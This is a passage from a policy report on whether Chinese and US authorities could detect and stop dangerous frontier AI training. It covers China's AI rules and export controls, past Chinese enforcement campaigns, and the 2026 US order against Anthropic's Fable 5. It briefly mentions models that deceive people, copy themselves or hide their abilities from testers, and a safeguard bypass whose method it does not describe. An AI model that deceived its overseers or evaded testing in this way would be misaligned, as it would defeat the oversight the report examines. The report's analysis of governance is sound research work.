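The 2024 requirements also told companies to pay attention to longer-term dangers, such as models that deceive people, copy themselves or help someone make a biological weapon, but included no test for any of these. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues propose to fill this gap by requiring companies to test for dangerous abilities.

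Chinese policy documents go further than the tests do. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which the standards committee first published in 2024, is an official list of risks and recommended precautions. Version 2.0, from September 2025, warns that people could lose control of AI and that models could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Version 3.0 has since appeared. The Framework is guidance, so a company that ignores it breaks no law. The industry ministry also has a safety benchmark, a standard set of scored tests run by a research institute under the ministry, but a bad score does not oblige a developer to stop anything.

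The committee behind the Framework also drafts the standards that companies follow when they file with the CAC. Companies could therefore be required to test for a danger a year or two after the Framework describes it, without any new legislation. The test would still come at the end of training, when the model already exists.

### Announcement No. 48

In October 2026 the Chinese government set numerical limits for large models, but to control exports. *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026), a joint notice from China's commerce and science ministries, proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of banned and restricted technology exports. Of these, 23 are AI technologies, including large models, computing clusters and agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). The public had until November 15 to comment.

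The limits for large models became widely known through Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. According to Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, the account listed three tests, any one of which appears to be enough:

- the developer used more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train the model;
- the model has more than 2 trillion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts;
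- the model's capability is among the top ten in the world.

The draft would cover some models regardless of their size. China's data laws single out "core data" and, one level below it, "important data." The draft would ban the export of large models trained on core data and restrict those trained on important data. It would also restrict agents above a set level of performance and ban the export of agents built mainly for defense, critical infrastructure or core government work.

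In CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a commerce ministry spokesperson said the export controls should prevent technology from getting out of control and keep AI under human control at all times. The spokesperson's examples were narrower, covering technologies such as AI that writes and mutates malicious code, which non-state groups or other malicious actors could use against critical infrastructure, defense systems or core government networks. A government can worry about who gets hold of such technology without worrying that its own developers will lose control of a model.

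One part of the announcement took effect immediately. Until the final catalogue comes into force, anyone exporting a listed technology must first register on the commerce ministry's website. This applies to selling the technology abroad, licensing it for use abroad and giving a foreigner control of its owner, including in deals already in progress. The exporter must decide for itself whether its technology is listed. To register, it must identify itself and the recipient, describe the technology and its intended use, and estimate the deal's value.

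Registration doesn't seem to have delayed anyone. On October 22, six days after the announcement, Yuyuan Tantian said that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered and could now release models openly and license them overseas. Neither company had confirmed this when Stan wrote.

Under the draft, a company that keeps a model on its own machines in China and lets foreigners use it over the internet is not exporting technology, but a company that installs a restricted model on computers abroad is (Xie and Huang, 2026, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, Xinhua). *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, notes that this could let DeepSeek and Alibaba keep expanding abroad while Beijing monitors the more sensitive transfers.

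The table sets the draft beside the Interim Measures. A "restricted model" is one that meets any of the draft's tests for restriction.

| What a Chinese developer does | Interim Measures, 2023 | Draft export rules, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trains a model in China and uses it only in-house | Exempt | Outside the rules |
| Offers a chatbot to the public in China | Security assessment and filing | Outside the rules |
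| Lets users abroad reach the model through an app or website | Exempt if it has no public users in China | Outside the rules |
| Installs a restricted model on a foreign customer's computers | Exempt if it has no public users in China | Needs an export license |
| Runs a restricted model in its own cloud abroad | Exempt if it has no public users in China | May get an automatic license |
| Publishes the weights of a restricted model | Unclear | Automatic license |

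The policy treats open weights oddly, given that it is supposed to stop dangerous technology from spreading. A company may have to wait while officials consider a license to give a restricted model to one foreign customer, but the license is automatic if it gives the same model to the whole world. The commerce ministry says such exports can go ahead almost as soon as the company reports them. After that, the model is in the public domain and the rules no longer apply. The ministry says it wants to support open-source development.

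Two months before the announcement, Webster (2026) wrote in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance openness against control. In a speech that July, Xi had called for open source and sharing, and then for AI that stays secure and controllable. The draft leans towards openness, but even an automatic license lets the ministry see who is about to publish what, and officials could later make the license harder to get.

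### Could the export limits work at home?

Announcement No. 48 does not limit what anyone may train in China, but a domestic rule that did would need numbers similar to those in the announcement.

The compute limit is a hundred times the level at which MIRI's draft treaty would ban training, and about 25 times what DeepSeek used for R1, by the estimate in MIRI's paper. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would take about 290 days to reach it. A run that long gives a government time to find it and step in, but a domestic rule with the same limit would not cover smaller runs.

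Officials could apply the limits on compute and parameters before training begins. A developer has to choose the size of its model and book the machines in advance, so it roughly knows both numbers and could declare them. An inspector could later compare the declaration with the chips and electricity the developer used.

The top-ten test can't work in advance, since nobody can rank a model that doesn't exist yet. It could, however, catch a model that had reached the frontier with unusually little compute, which the other two tests would miss. But a model's rank also depends on what other developers release. If they release ten better models over the summer, a Chinese model that was in the top ten in May drops out by September, though it is just as dangerous as before.

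The commerce ministry intends the controls to loosen in this way, and promises to take technologies off the list once they are no longer advanced. This makes sense for protecting a commercial or military lead, because there is little point in guarding technology that everyone has. But a model that could help someone make a pathogen is still dangerous after a better one comes out.

A domestic version would also need a different legal basis. The announcement relies on China's Foreign Trade Law and its regulations on technology imports and exports, which give the commerce ministry no authority over a model that stays in the country. Officials would have to apply the rule when training starts and check the developer's figures themselves. They would also have to cover military and state laboratories, which may never export anything and so would never appear in the ministry's register.

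### The AI law China is still writing

A general AI law could provide that legal basis. China's cabinet put one on its legislative plan in 2023, but the country still had no single national AI law by November 2026, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). Justice minister He Rong had said that spring that the government would speed up its study of AI legislation during the year.

The latest promise came on November 3 from Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's state planning agency. Wang said the government would speed up work on a basic, comprehensive AI law, along with legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI. It would also create safety standards and ethical guidelines for the whole life cycle of an AI system. The news summary site AiSeek found no timetable in reports of the plan (*China prepares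 AI safety rules spanning development to deployment*, 2026).

Wang's phrase is the clearest official sign so far that Chinese rules may apply before a model's release, since the life of an AI system includes its training. But Wang used the phrase about standards and guidelines, and many Chinese standards are voluntary. A standard could set out how developers should keep a careful record of a training run without giving any official the power to stop it. Provisions in law can also be general. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 commits the state to stronger risk monitoring and safety supervision of AI, and the same article commits it to supporting AI research and building more computing power.

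A group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences proposed something stronger in 2023. Its model law would have required a permit before anyone could develop or provide AI on a "negative list" of risky kinds. Scholars at Zhejiang University published another draft in October 2026. Neither draft binds the government, but the 2023 text shows that Chinese legal scholars have considered licensing development as well as release.

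### What Beijing could know, stop and judge

China's rules give the state a good deal of information about finished products but less about who is training what. The registry shows the CAC which companies have public chatbots and how they prepared their data, but a developer files only when it is ready to launch. At least 60 of the 305 models in 36Kr's 2024 count came from academic institutions, some of which may never have planned a public service and so had no reason to file. None of the rules requires a developer to report how many chips it is using for a training run, or for how long.

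Officials learn more about the largest companies informally. Reuters reported in July 2026 that the authorities had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Beijing can evidently ask the leading developers about work in progress, but it is much less likely to talk to a small laboratory that rents its chips.

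No published rule clearly allows an official to halt a training run because the model is becoming dangerous. The CAC can keep a product off the Chinese market, and the commerce ministry can stop a company from sending the technology abroad. Ethics committees can end a project, but they belong to the institutions they supervise. The lack of a clear rule may matter less in China than elsewhere, because the party leadership can stop a company without a statute that allows it. It matters more for China's credibility, because American officials could check how a law is applied but cannot do the same for a power that exists only at the leadership's discretion. If a law required permits for training above a certain size, for example, they could read it and ask how many permits the government had refused.

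Regulators would also have to judge whether a model is dangerous. After several hundred filings, the CAC and whoever tests models for it have experience with pre-launch testing that few governments can match. But they have tested mostly for political content, using accounts much like an ordinary user's. To find out whether an unfinished model can design a pathogen or hide its abilities from testers, they would need specialists, deeper access to the model and a reason to examine it before the company was ready to sell it. Even then, it isn't certain whom the testers would tell, since according to Asia Society no government body is clearly in charge of such work.

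## Whether Beijing's orders reach companies and provinces

China's leaders could order a company to stop training a model without waiting for a law authorizing it, but they would depend on ministries, provincial governments and city offices to carry out the order. Some officials would lose money or prestige by enforcing it. In earlier bans, Beijing shut down large, visible activities within weeks but did much worse against people who hid, especially when local officials helped them.

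### From the leadership to the laboratory

An order to halt an AGI project would probably come from Xi or the Politburo Standing Committee, the handful of men who run the party. Party commissions, each covering a field such as cyberspace or science, pass the leadership's decisions to the ministries. The ministries instruct their provincial and city branches, which deal with the company. These branches usually answer to the local government as well as the ministry, and the local government often pays them and influences who gets promoted.

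Several senior leaders share responsibility for AI, and by Asia Society's account Xi has avoided putting one of them in charge of all of it. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, holds a post in the party commission above the CAC, so a warning from the CAC would probably reach Xi quickly. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang helps coordinate state-backed AI and chip programs, and another vice premier, Zhang Guoqing, has influence over computing infrastructure. The military has small units in cities such as Shenzhen and Chongqing that look for useful commercial breakthroughs and report them upward through its own channel. Xi could therefore hear from one official that a model was dangerous and from another that the military needed it.

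In China, as in the United States, the bodies that can test frontier models lack the power to stop them. Asia Society adds that the Chinese institutes don't seem to work as closely with developers as CAISI does with American ones. They also don't seem to have an arrangement with the police ministry for testing models under classified conditions. An institute that found something alarming would have to convince a ministry, which might then have to argue with another that wanted the project to continue.

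A more senior agency can settle such disputes. In sensitive cases, the commerce ministry may begin the work, and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, can then intervene with greater authority. This may be enough for one famous laboratory, because senior leaders can give it their full attention, but they could not do that for hundreds of small developers.

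Companies can resist too. The National Data Administration, created in 2023, reportedly met resistance when it tried to list the data held by large technology companies. A national inventory of AI chips would require similar disclosures from them.

Even a clear order may lose its force over time. Chinese agencies often enforce rules in campaigns. The leadership names a priority, inspectors arrive in large numbers for a few weeks or months, and officials publish the totals and move on. A campaign can overwhelm local resistance while it lasts, but a ban on AGI would have to hold for years, and a violator who expects the campaign to end can wait.

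### The ban on cryptocurrency mining

The closest precedent is Beijing's 2021 ban on cryptocurrency mining, because it restricted computing itself. Miners run specialized chips around the clock to verify transactions in a currency such as Bitcoin, and receive coins in return. Like AI developers, the larger miners fill warehouses with chips and use a lot of electricity.

China's share of the world's Bitcoin mining had already fallen from 75.5 percent in September 2019 to 46 percent in April 2021, according to Cambridge University estimates quoted in Tom's Hardware's *China's Bitcoin Mining Dominance Was Slipping Before the Crackdown Started*. In June, when the government ordered mines to close, the Bitcoin network's total computing power fell by 38 percent. Rauchs (2021), in *Geographic shift*, notes that this was roughly China's share just before the crackdown, which suggests that Chinese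 miners stopped together. The Cambridge researchers recorded almost no mining in China in July and August.

In September the recorded share jumped to 22 percent. Miners could hardly have built that many hidden sites in a month. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022), many had probably never stopped mining. They had used foreign proxy servers to hide their location, then switched to Chinese ones once they felt safer.

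The summer's figure of zero was therefore almost certainly too low. The 38 percent fall in the network's total is better evidence, because a working machine adds to that total even if the miner disguises its location. Beijing probably closed most of the industry in about a month, though a sizable part survived.

On September 24, the NDRC and ten other authorities issued a joint notice to eliminate the remaining mining, the news site Forkast reported. Local officials had to look for abnormal electricity use, call in miners' loans and end their tax breaks. Yet the Cambridge estimates imply that Chinese mining grew about 30 percent between September and January, although some of that apparent growth may have come from existing miners who stopped hiding their location.

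Five years after the ban, China still has the world's third-largest Bitcoin mining industry. Philpot (2026), in *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*, puts its share of global mining power at 12 percent. By that estimate, Chinese miners have nearly four times the computing power that Cambridge recorded in September 2021, though the two figures come from different organizations and newer machines are far more efficient. Philpot also reports that enforcement in Xinjiang is still reducing covert mining.

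Beijing had trouble getting parts of the state itself to follow its ban on cryptocurrency mining. Officials traced many of the miners through the internet addresses revealed when they connected to a pool, an online service that combines the work of many machines. In Jiangsu province, officials found about 4,500 such addresses and traced about a fifth of them to public institutions, according to Fortune's *Hundreds of banned crypto miners were using electricity at China's state firms* (2021). In neighboring Zhejiang, inspectors raided 20 state-owned entities and found 14 of them mining on their own initiative, Forkast reported.

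The Jiangsu miners used about 260,000 kilowatt-hours a day, or 0.01 percent of the province's electricity. The same power would run roughly 7,500 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common type for AI training, together with their servers and cooling. If each chip did 400 trillion useful operations a second, the chips would pass the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in MIRI's draft treaty in about four days. A load that small would be hard to notice in a province's power records. Inspectors would also lack one of their best clues to mining, a connection to a mining pool, because training a model requires nothing similar.

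A local official can help a company hide its business from other officials. Xiao Yi, the party chief of Fuzhou, a city in Jiangxi province, gave mining companies financial support and electricity from 2017 to 2021. Shen (2023), in *Crypto-mining Chinese official given life in prison*, reports that mining used a tenth of the city's electricity while one company posed as a big-data and cloud computing business. Xiao told the company to "put up a performance" when other officials inspected it. The mine had begun as a $1.69 billion deal for a "supercomputer computing service center," according to TechNode's *Corrupt Chinese official case offers clues on the country's crypto mining ban* (2021).

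In 2023 a court sentenced Xiao to life in prison. Xiao had also taken about 125 million yuan ($17 million) in bribes, so it's unclear from the sentence what punishment an official would get for only hiding a data center. An AGI developer could keep up the disguise more easily than Xiao's miners did, because its chips really could do ordinary cloud computing during a visit.

### A banned gas that foreigners found first

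CFC-11 is a gas that manufacturers once used to make insulating foam. It destroys ozone, and countries agreed to stop producing it by 2010 under an international treaty, the Montreal Protocol. By 2013 its concentration in the air was declining more slowly than scientists expected, and they came to suspect that someone was making it again.

Stations in South Korea and Japan detected CFC-11 in air blown over from China. Matthew Rigby and colleagues, in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China* (2019), traced about half of the global increase in emissions to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces. Campaigners from the Environmental Investigation Agency had meanwhile gone to the factories, and *New EIA report uncovers illegal CFC-11 production and use in China* describes evidence that 18 companies in ten provinces were using the gas.

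One factory kept a stock of the legal alternative to CFC-11, a banned gas, "just for show" in case inspectors came, and producers of CFC-11 moved often to avoid inspections, according to Plastics Today's *Surge in atmospheric CFC-11 levels points to illegal Chinese use*. Factories risked using CFC-11 because it made better foam and cost about $150 a tonne less.

Chinese inspectors had caught very little of this. From 2010 to mid-2018 the authorities uncovered 14 cases involving CFC-11 and destroyed 84 tons of it, China Daily reported. At the height of the violation, eastern China was releasing about 7,000 tonnes a year more than before, so the amount destroyed over those eight years was about 1 percent of one year's excess. In late May 2019 an environment ministry spokesman said its investigations had not found large-scale illegal use, according to Caixin Global's *China Continues to Dispute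 Mounting CFC Pollution Evidence* (2019).

The ministry nevertheless sent eleven working groups around the country that summer, according to the trade publication Cooling Post. A foam maker's legal representative later went to prison, and the company paid a 700,000 yuan ($98,000) fine.

Emissions from eastern China fell from about 15,000 tonnes a year in 2014–2017 to about 5,000 in 2019, according to the US atmospheric agency, NOAA (2021). That was slightly below the level before the violation. The fall had begun by 2018, so the campaign of summer 2019 can't have caused all of it. NOAA could not rule out that some production continued, and foam made with the illegal gas will keep leaking it.

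Beijing can evidently end a widespread, hidden violation, even one it plays down in public. But the pressure to do so came from foreigners who could measure the air from outside China.

### Smog and the provinces that hid it

Beijing had better information of its own when it fought smog. In 2013 the government told the region around the capital to cut fine-particle pollution by a quarter by 2017.

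To stop local governments from under-reporting air pollution, Beijing replaced hand-collected readings with automatic monitors that reported in real time. Michael Greenstone and colleagues found in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (2022) that reported particle pollution rose 35 percent when a city switched, a sign that officials had been understating it. Some officials then tampered with the monitors. In Xi'an in 2016, environmental staff stuffed cotton into the air intakes, and a court later sent them to prison.

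From 2016 the central government also sent inspection teams that did not answer to the provinces. By the end of 2017 the authorities had held about 18,000 people to account. Fine-particle pollution in the city of Beijing fell by about a third between 2013 and 2017, although it remained well above the national limit.

Beijing can therefore overcome local protection if it has its own sensors and inspectors. Yet in the years when these teams investigated smog in Shandong and Hebei, those provinces were also the main sources of eastern China's new emissions of CFC-11, which does not cause smog. Similarly, an official who visits an AI company to check its political filters could miss a dangerous training run there.

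### Fentanyl and the price of cooperation

Fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, has killed hundreds of thousands of Americans, and Chinese chemical companies have supplied much of the trade. China at first banned versions of the drug one at a time, so chemists altered the molecule slightly and sold the new version legally. In May 2019, after Xi promised Trump he would act, China began controlling the whole family of fentanyl drugs. Direct shipments to the United States fell steeply, but Chinese suppliers then sold the ingredients to Mexican cartels, which made the drug themselves. Developers could respond similarly to a ban on AI models above a certain size by moving to whatever lay just outside it.

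American investigators exposed much of the new trade through seizures and undercover purchases, but Beijing's response depended on its relations with Washington. In August 2022 China suspended cooperation on narcotics in retaliation for US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. It resumed cooperation after Biden and Xi met in November 2023, and brought three more ingredients under control in September 2024. In November 2025, after Trump agreed to halve a tariff linked to fentanyl, China restricted exports of 13 chemicals to the United States, Mexico and Canada.

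American overdose deaths fell sharply in 2024, though researchers disagree about how much Chinese enforcement contributed. The timing of China's measures suggests that Beijing could have done more earlier and withheld some enforcement to use in bargaining. Under an AGI agreement, a quarrel over Taiwan might likewise lead Beijing to stop sharing information about the developers it had caught. But Beijing would have more reason to keep policing developers than it has with fentanyl, because fentanyl kills few people in China and an uncontrolled AI could kill many.

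### One scientist and two companies

In November 2018 the biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. Chinese guidelines had forbidden this since 2003. He had raised his own money, put together a private team and used a forged ethics approval. The public learned of the experiment from the American magazine *MIT Technology Review*, and then from He's own videos.

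The authorities responded quickly. Investigators in Guangdong province published their first findings within two months, and in December 2019 a court sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan (about $430,000). Because the guidelines carried no criminal penalty, prosecutors had to charge him with practicing medicine illegally. China made implanting gene-edited embryos a crime in 2021, after a third child had been born. None of this could undo the experiment, and Beijing might be equally unable to undo the work of a small AI laboratory that succeeded in secret.

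Ant Group had to disclose its business to officials because it needed their approval for its 2020 share sale. The Shanghai exchange suspended the sale, which would have raised about $34 billion, ten days after the critical speech by Ant's founder, Jack Ma, and two days before completion. Beijing could move that fast because officials already had the company's documents and only had to withhold approval, which a developer training a model in-house does not seek.

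A company may not comply when Beijing hints instead of ordering. In 2021 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) reportedly urged Didi, a ride-hailing company, to postpone its share sale in New York, but Didi went ahead on June 30. Two days later the CAC opened an investigation, and within the week it had ordered app stores to remove Didi's main app. Didi left the New York exchange the next year and paid a fine of 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion). The punishment was severe enough to frighten other companies, but it came after the share sale the CAC had wanted to delay. An AGI developer could also ignore an informal warning, and Beijing might not get another chance to stop it.

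### What the CAC punishes in AI

The CAC has followed the campaign pattern in policing AI. In April 2025 it began a three-month campaign against the misuse of AI. In June it reported that during the first phase it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products (including apps, mini-programs and agents), removed more than 960,000 pieces of illegal or harmful content and acted against more than 3,700 accounts.

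The offenders included services that "undressed" people in photographs or cloned faces and voices without consent, chatbots whose providers had skipped the required filing, and sellers of illegal AI tools. The campaign also covered unlawful training data and missing labels on AI-generated content. Its second phase targeted rumors, impersonation, pornography and material harmful to children.

These totals show that the CAC can reach thousands of small providers, which matters if falling costs let more developers build a dangerous model. But nearly all of these providers were doing something in public, so the CAC could find them by searching app stores and social media and end the offense by having a platform delete something. The campaign summary mentions no developer that had to stop training because its model was becoming too capable.

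The usual penalties were also light. A provider that loses an app can release another under a different name, and the published totals don't show how many did.

### How an AGI project compares

The leading Chinese AI developers resemble Ant. They are few and famous, their founders and most of their staff live in China, and their largest data centers need power and land that officials have to approve. If the leadership ordered DeepSeek or Alibaba to stop a training run, the company would very probably obey within days, because its executives have more to lose than the owners of a foam factory and have seen what happened to Ma.

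A hidden project would be more like the Fuzhou mine or the CFC-11 factories. It could use equipment with lawful uses, in a city whose leaders had boasted about their new computing center. Xiao protected miners for about four years, and CFC-11 emissions rose for roughly five before scientists announced their findings. A prohibited training run might need only months, or days at the lower limits some treaty plans propose.

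A ban on AGI also needs a much higher rate of success than bans on Bitcoin mining or CFC-11. Closing 80 percent of China's Bitcoin mines would save most of the electricity they used, and cutting its CFC-11 emissions by two-thirds could let the ozone layer recover. But stopping 80 percent of dangerous AI projects might achieve very little, since one of the others could produce the system the ban was meant to prevent. A developer could also keep a model more easily than a mine or a stock of gas, by copying the file before inspectors arrive.

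Beijing's orders reach the large AI developers, but they reach small or hidden ones only after somebody outside the local government notices them. In several of these cases, that person was a foreigner. The smog campaign suggests that Beijing could address this with automatic records of chip use sent straight to the capital, and with inspectors who don't depend on the province and can recognize a dangerous training run. China has built such a system before, but it took several years and the leadership had to care a great deal about the result.

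When China's leadership is angry, it punishes violators more harshly than almost any Western government would, as it did Xiao and Didi. For most offenders, though, the likely penalty has been a modest fine or a deleted app. Foam makers broke an international ban to save $150 a tonne because they didn't expect to be caught. A developer that expected AGI to be worth trillions could accept a much higher risk of being caught.

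## Whether Washington can stop an American developer

In June 2026, the US government got an American company to withdraw its most capable public AI model about a day after hearing that the model might be dangerous. But no federal law clearly lets an official stop a model that is still in training, and Washington depends on developers for most of what it knows about such models.

### The order on Fable 5

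Anthropic released two versions of a new model on June 9. Fable 5, for the general public, had safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners that defend computer systems.

On the evening of June 11, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials that it had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reconstructs the next day from sources on both sides. Officials tried for hours to persuade Anthropic to pull the model, but failed. According to a company source, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes at 1 p.m. to take both versions down. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

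Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national access to either version. This covered everyone who was neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The letter did not order a shutdown, and Americans could lawfully have kept using both versions. But the order took effect at once, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Anthropic therefore cut everyone off.

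Anthropic objected in public but complied. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the letter gave no specific details of the danger. Anthropic's technical staff then met officials almost every day, according to a Reuters story in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Two weeks later, Lutnick let a list of approved organizations use Mythos again. He wrote that the talks had "yielded significant progress," according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

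Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and found that it blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. The company also promised the government earlier access to important new models, along with staff and computing power to test them. Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, announcing the decision in a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable returned the next day.

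An order from Washington can evidently reach a leading developer within hours. But Anthropic was an easy company to reach because it is famous, it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and its chief executive had argued that same month that the government should be able to block dangerous releases. A developer hiding a prohibited model would have no customers to lose and would not want to cooperate.

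### Who judged the danger

The government never published its technical case, so it is hard to assess. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, describing the flaw as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon." Anthropic later reported that every model it tested could write the same attack code, including its own older models and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had a commercial interest in that result, but Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report, also thought the government's response went far beyond what the report justified.

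Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control arm, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told Congress in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk. Asked whether BIS had done that analysis, he said such work belonged to CAISI (S&P Global, 2026). He also said no other department had formally reviewed the order, since the law did not require it.

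According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers have since tested Fable's old and new safeguards and agree that both are extremely strong. If so, CAISI either changed its mind after June 12 or had little influence on the order. An American official with power over a model can evidently decide what to do without the agreement of the people who can test it. Washington may therefore have stopped a fairly safe model in June, and it could also ignore a warning about a dangerous one.

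### Why an export order would not stop training

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which BIS privately tells a company that it now needs a license for certain exports. Commerce had often sent such letters to companies selling chips to China. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick's letter cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited a regulation that lets BIS require a license when an export might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

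Lawyers doubted that either fitted. Someone who uses Fable over the internet sends a question and gets an answer, while the model stays on its owner's servers. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to give BIS authority over remote access, which would have been unnecessary if BIS already had it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that BIS has said "potential access" to a technology does not count as releasing it.

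The strongest argument for the government is that a user can extract much of a model's ability by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. The *Harvard Law Review* essay finds this unconvincing because a programmer can also work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the rules don't treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

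Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of the order unprecedented. Four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick a letter asking whether he had skipped a notice process that the 2018 act requires (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, with the question of its authority still open.

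Even if Commerce was right about remote access, its theory would give it little power over training. Export law applies when something goes to a foreign country or a foreign person. An American engineer in Nevada who trains a model on chips in Texas exports nothing, however dangerous the model is.

Commerce could still disrupt the work. Rozenshtein thinks export law fits a model's weights much better than a customer's access. BIS could therefore forbid a developer to let foreign employees handle the weights of an unfinished model. Graylin and Rosenwasser put the foreign-born share of technical staff at the leading laboratories at up to 70 percent. But many of those people are citizens or permanent residents, and the company could continue with them and its American-born staff. Any developer can sort its employees by nationality. The June order became a total shutdown only because Anthropic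 couldn't do that with its customers.

### Emergency powers

A president who wanted to halt a dangerous training run would have to turn to older laws. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president put military orders ahead of civilian ones and allocate materials and facilities for national defense. In theory, an official could allocate a data center's chips to other work until the run could not continue. But Congress wrote the act to increase the supply of what the military needs, and a judge might not accept its use to restrict production.

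The act has been more useful for gathering information. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that used it to require companies to report any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, their safety tests and their largest computing clusters. President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office in January 2025. For a little over a year, the US government had a legal right to know about the largest runs while they were under way. A later president could restore the reporting requirement without a new law, provided Congress keeps renewing the act.

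The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 gives the president wide control over foreign transactions after declaring an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. The power covers only dealings in which a foreigner has an interest. An American company's AI run on its own chips might involve foreign investors, but that is a weak basis for stopping it. Congress has also exempted "informational materials" from the act, and Legion argues that an AI model's answers qualify.

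In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down tariffs that Trump had imposed under the same act. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes the "major questions" doctrine as central to that decision. Under this doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it decides matters of great economic or political importance. Stopping a company from building AGI would almost certainly count as such a matter.

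### What a judge might say

A developer could sue over an order to stop training, and the constitutional arguments would be about agency power, speech and searches. The developer's best argument seems to be that the agency lacks the power to give the order, because the government would be using a law written for something else. In 1952 President Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled against him within eight weeks, which is less time than a large training run can take.

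Export orders are harder to challenge in court. The 2018 act exempts them from the usual statute on judicial review, so a challenger generally has to show that the department violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded its powers. Showing that it weighed the evidence badly would not be enough. This may be one reason officials used export law in June.

The free-speech argument has a precedent in export control. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, challenged a rule that required a license to publish encryption software. A federal judge held that source code is speech, and an appeals panel agreed in 1999, though the court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case. A developer forbidden to publish a model's weights would rely on such rulings. They would help it less against a limit on training, because training a model doesn't communicate anything to anyone.

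The Supreme Court ruled in 1978, in a workplace safety case, that government inspectors generally need a warrant to enter a business that refuses them. They can get one without suspecting a violation if they are following a general inspection plan that treats companies neutrally. The court allows warrantless inspections in a few closely regulated trades, such as selling firearms, but AI development isn't one of them. Congress hasn't created inspectors for AI developers or given them rules to enforce. If it did, an inspector could probably enter a data center within days, even with the warrant requirement.

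A clear statute would therefore remove most of the legal risk. Rozenshtein and Rasser both want Congress to write one, and so does Anthropic, which called in its June statement for a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts." They are mainly concerned with the release of finished models, so the statute they want might not cover training.

### What developers agree to show

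Without such a law, officials learn about unfinished models mostly through agreements with the companies. CAISI has carried out more than 40 evaluations, many of them presumably under its voluntary arrangements with the five leading developers. In July 2026 it had roughly 30 staff and had received about $30 million in total since 2024, according to Rasser. Britain's equivalent spends about ten times as much. The Institute for Progress estimates that CAISI would need about $84 million a year to do its job properly.

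BIS can punish companies and has far more money than CAISI. It was spending $122 million a year on enforcement, four times what CAISI had received in total since 2024, and asked Congress in 2026 for $301 million. However, most of its work concerns goods and is unrelated to how AI models behave.

Other parts of the government have expertise that CAISI lacks. Asia Society notes that the Energy Department's nuclear security agency has tested Anthropic's models since April 2024, under top-secret conditions, for knowledge that could help someone build a nuclear weapon. Asia Society also reports that officials told CAISI in June 2026 to pause publication of its evaluations. A foreign government would then have had less public evidence of whether Washington was checking its developers.

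The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that Trump signed on June 2, added another voluntary arrangement. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models." A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before offering it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

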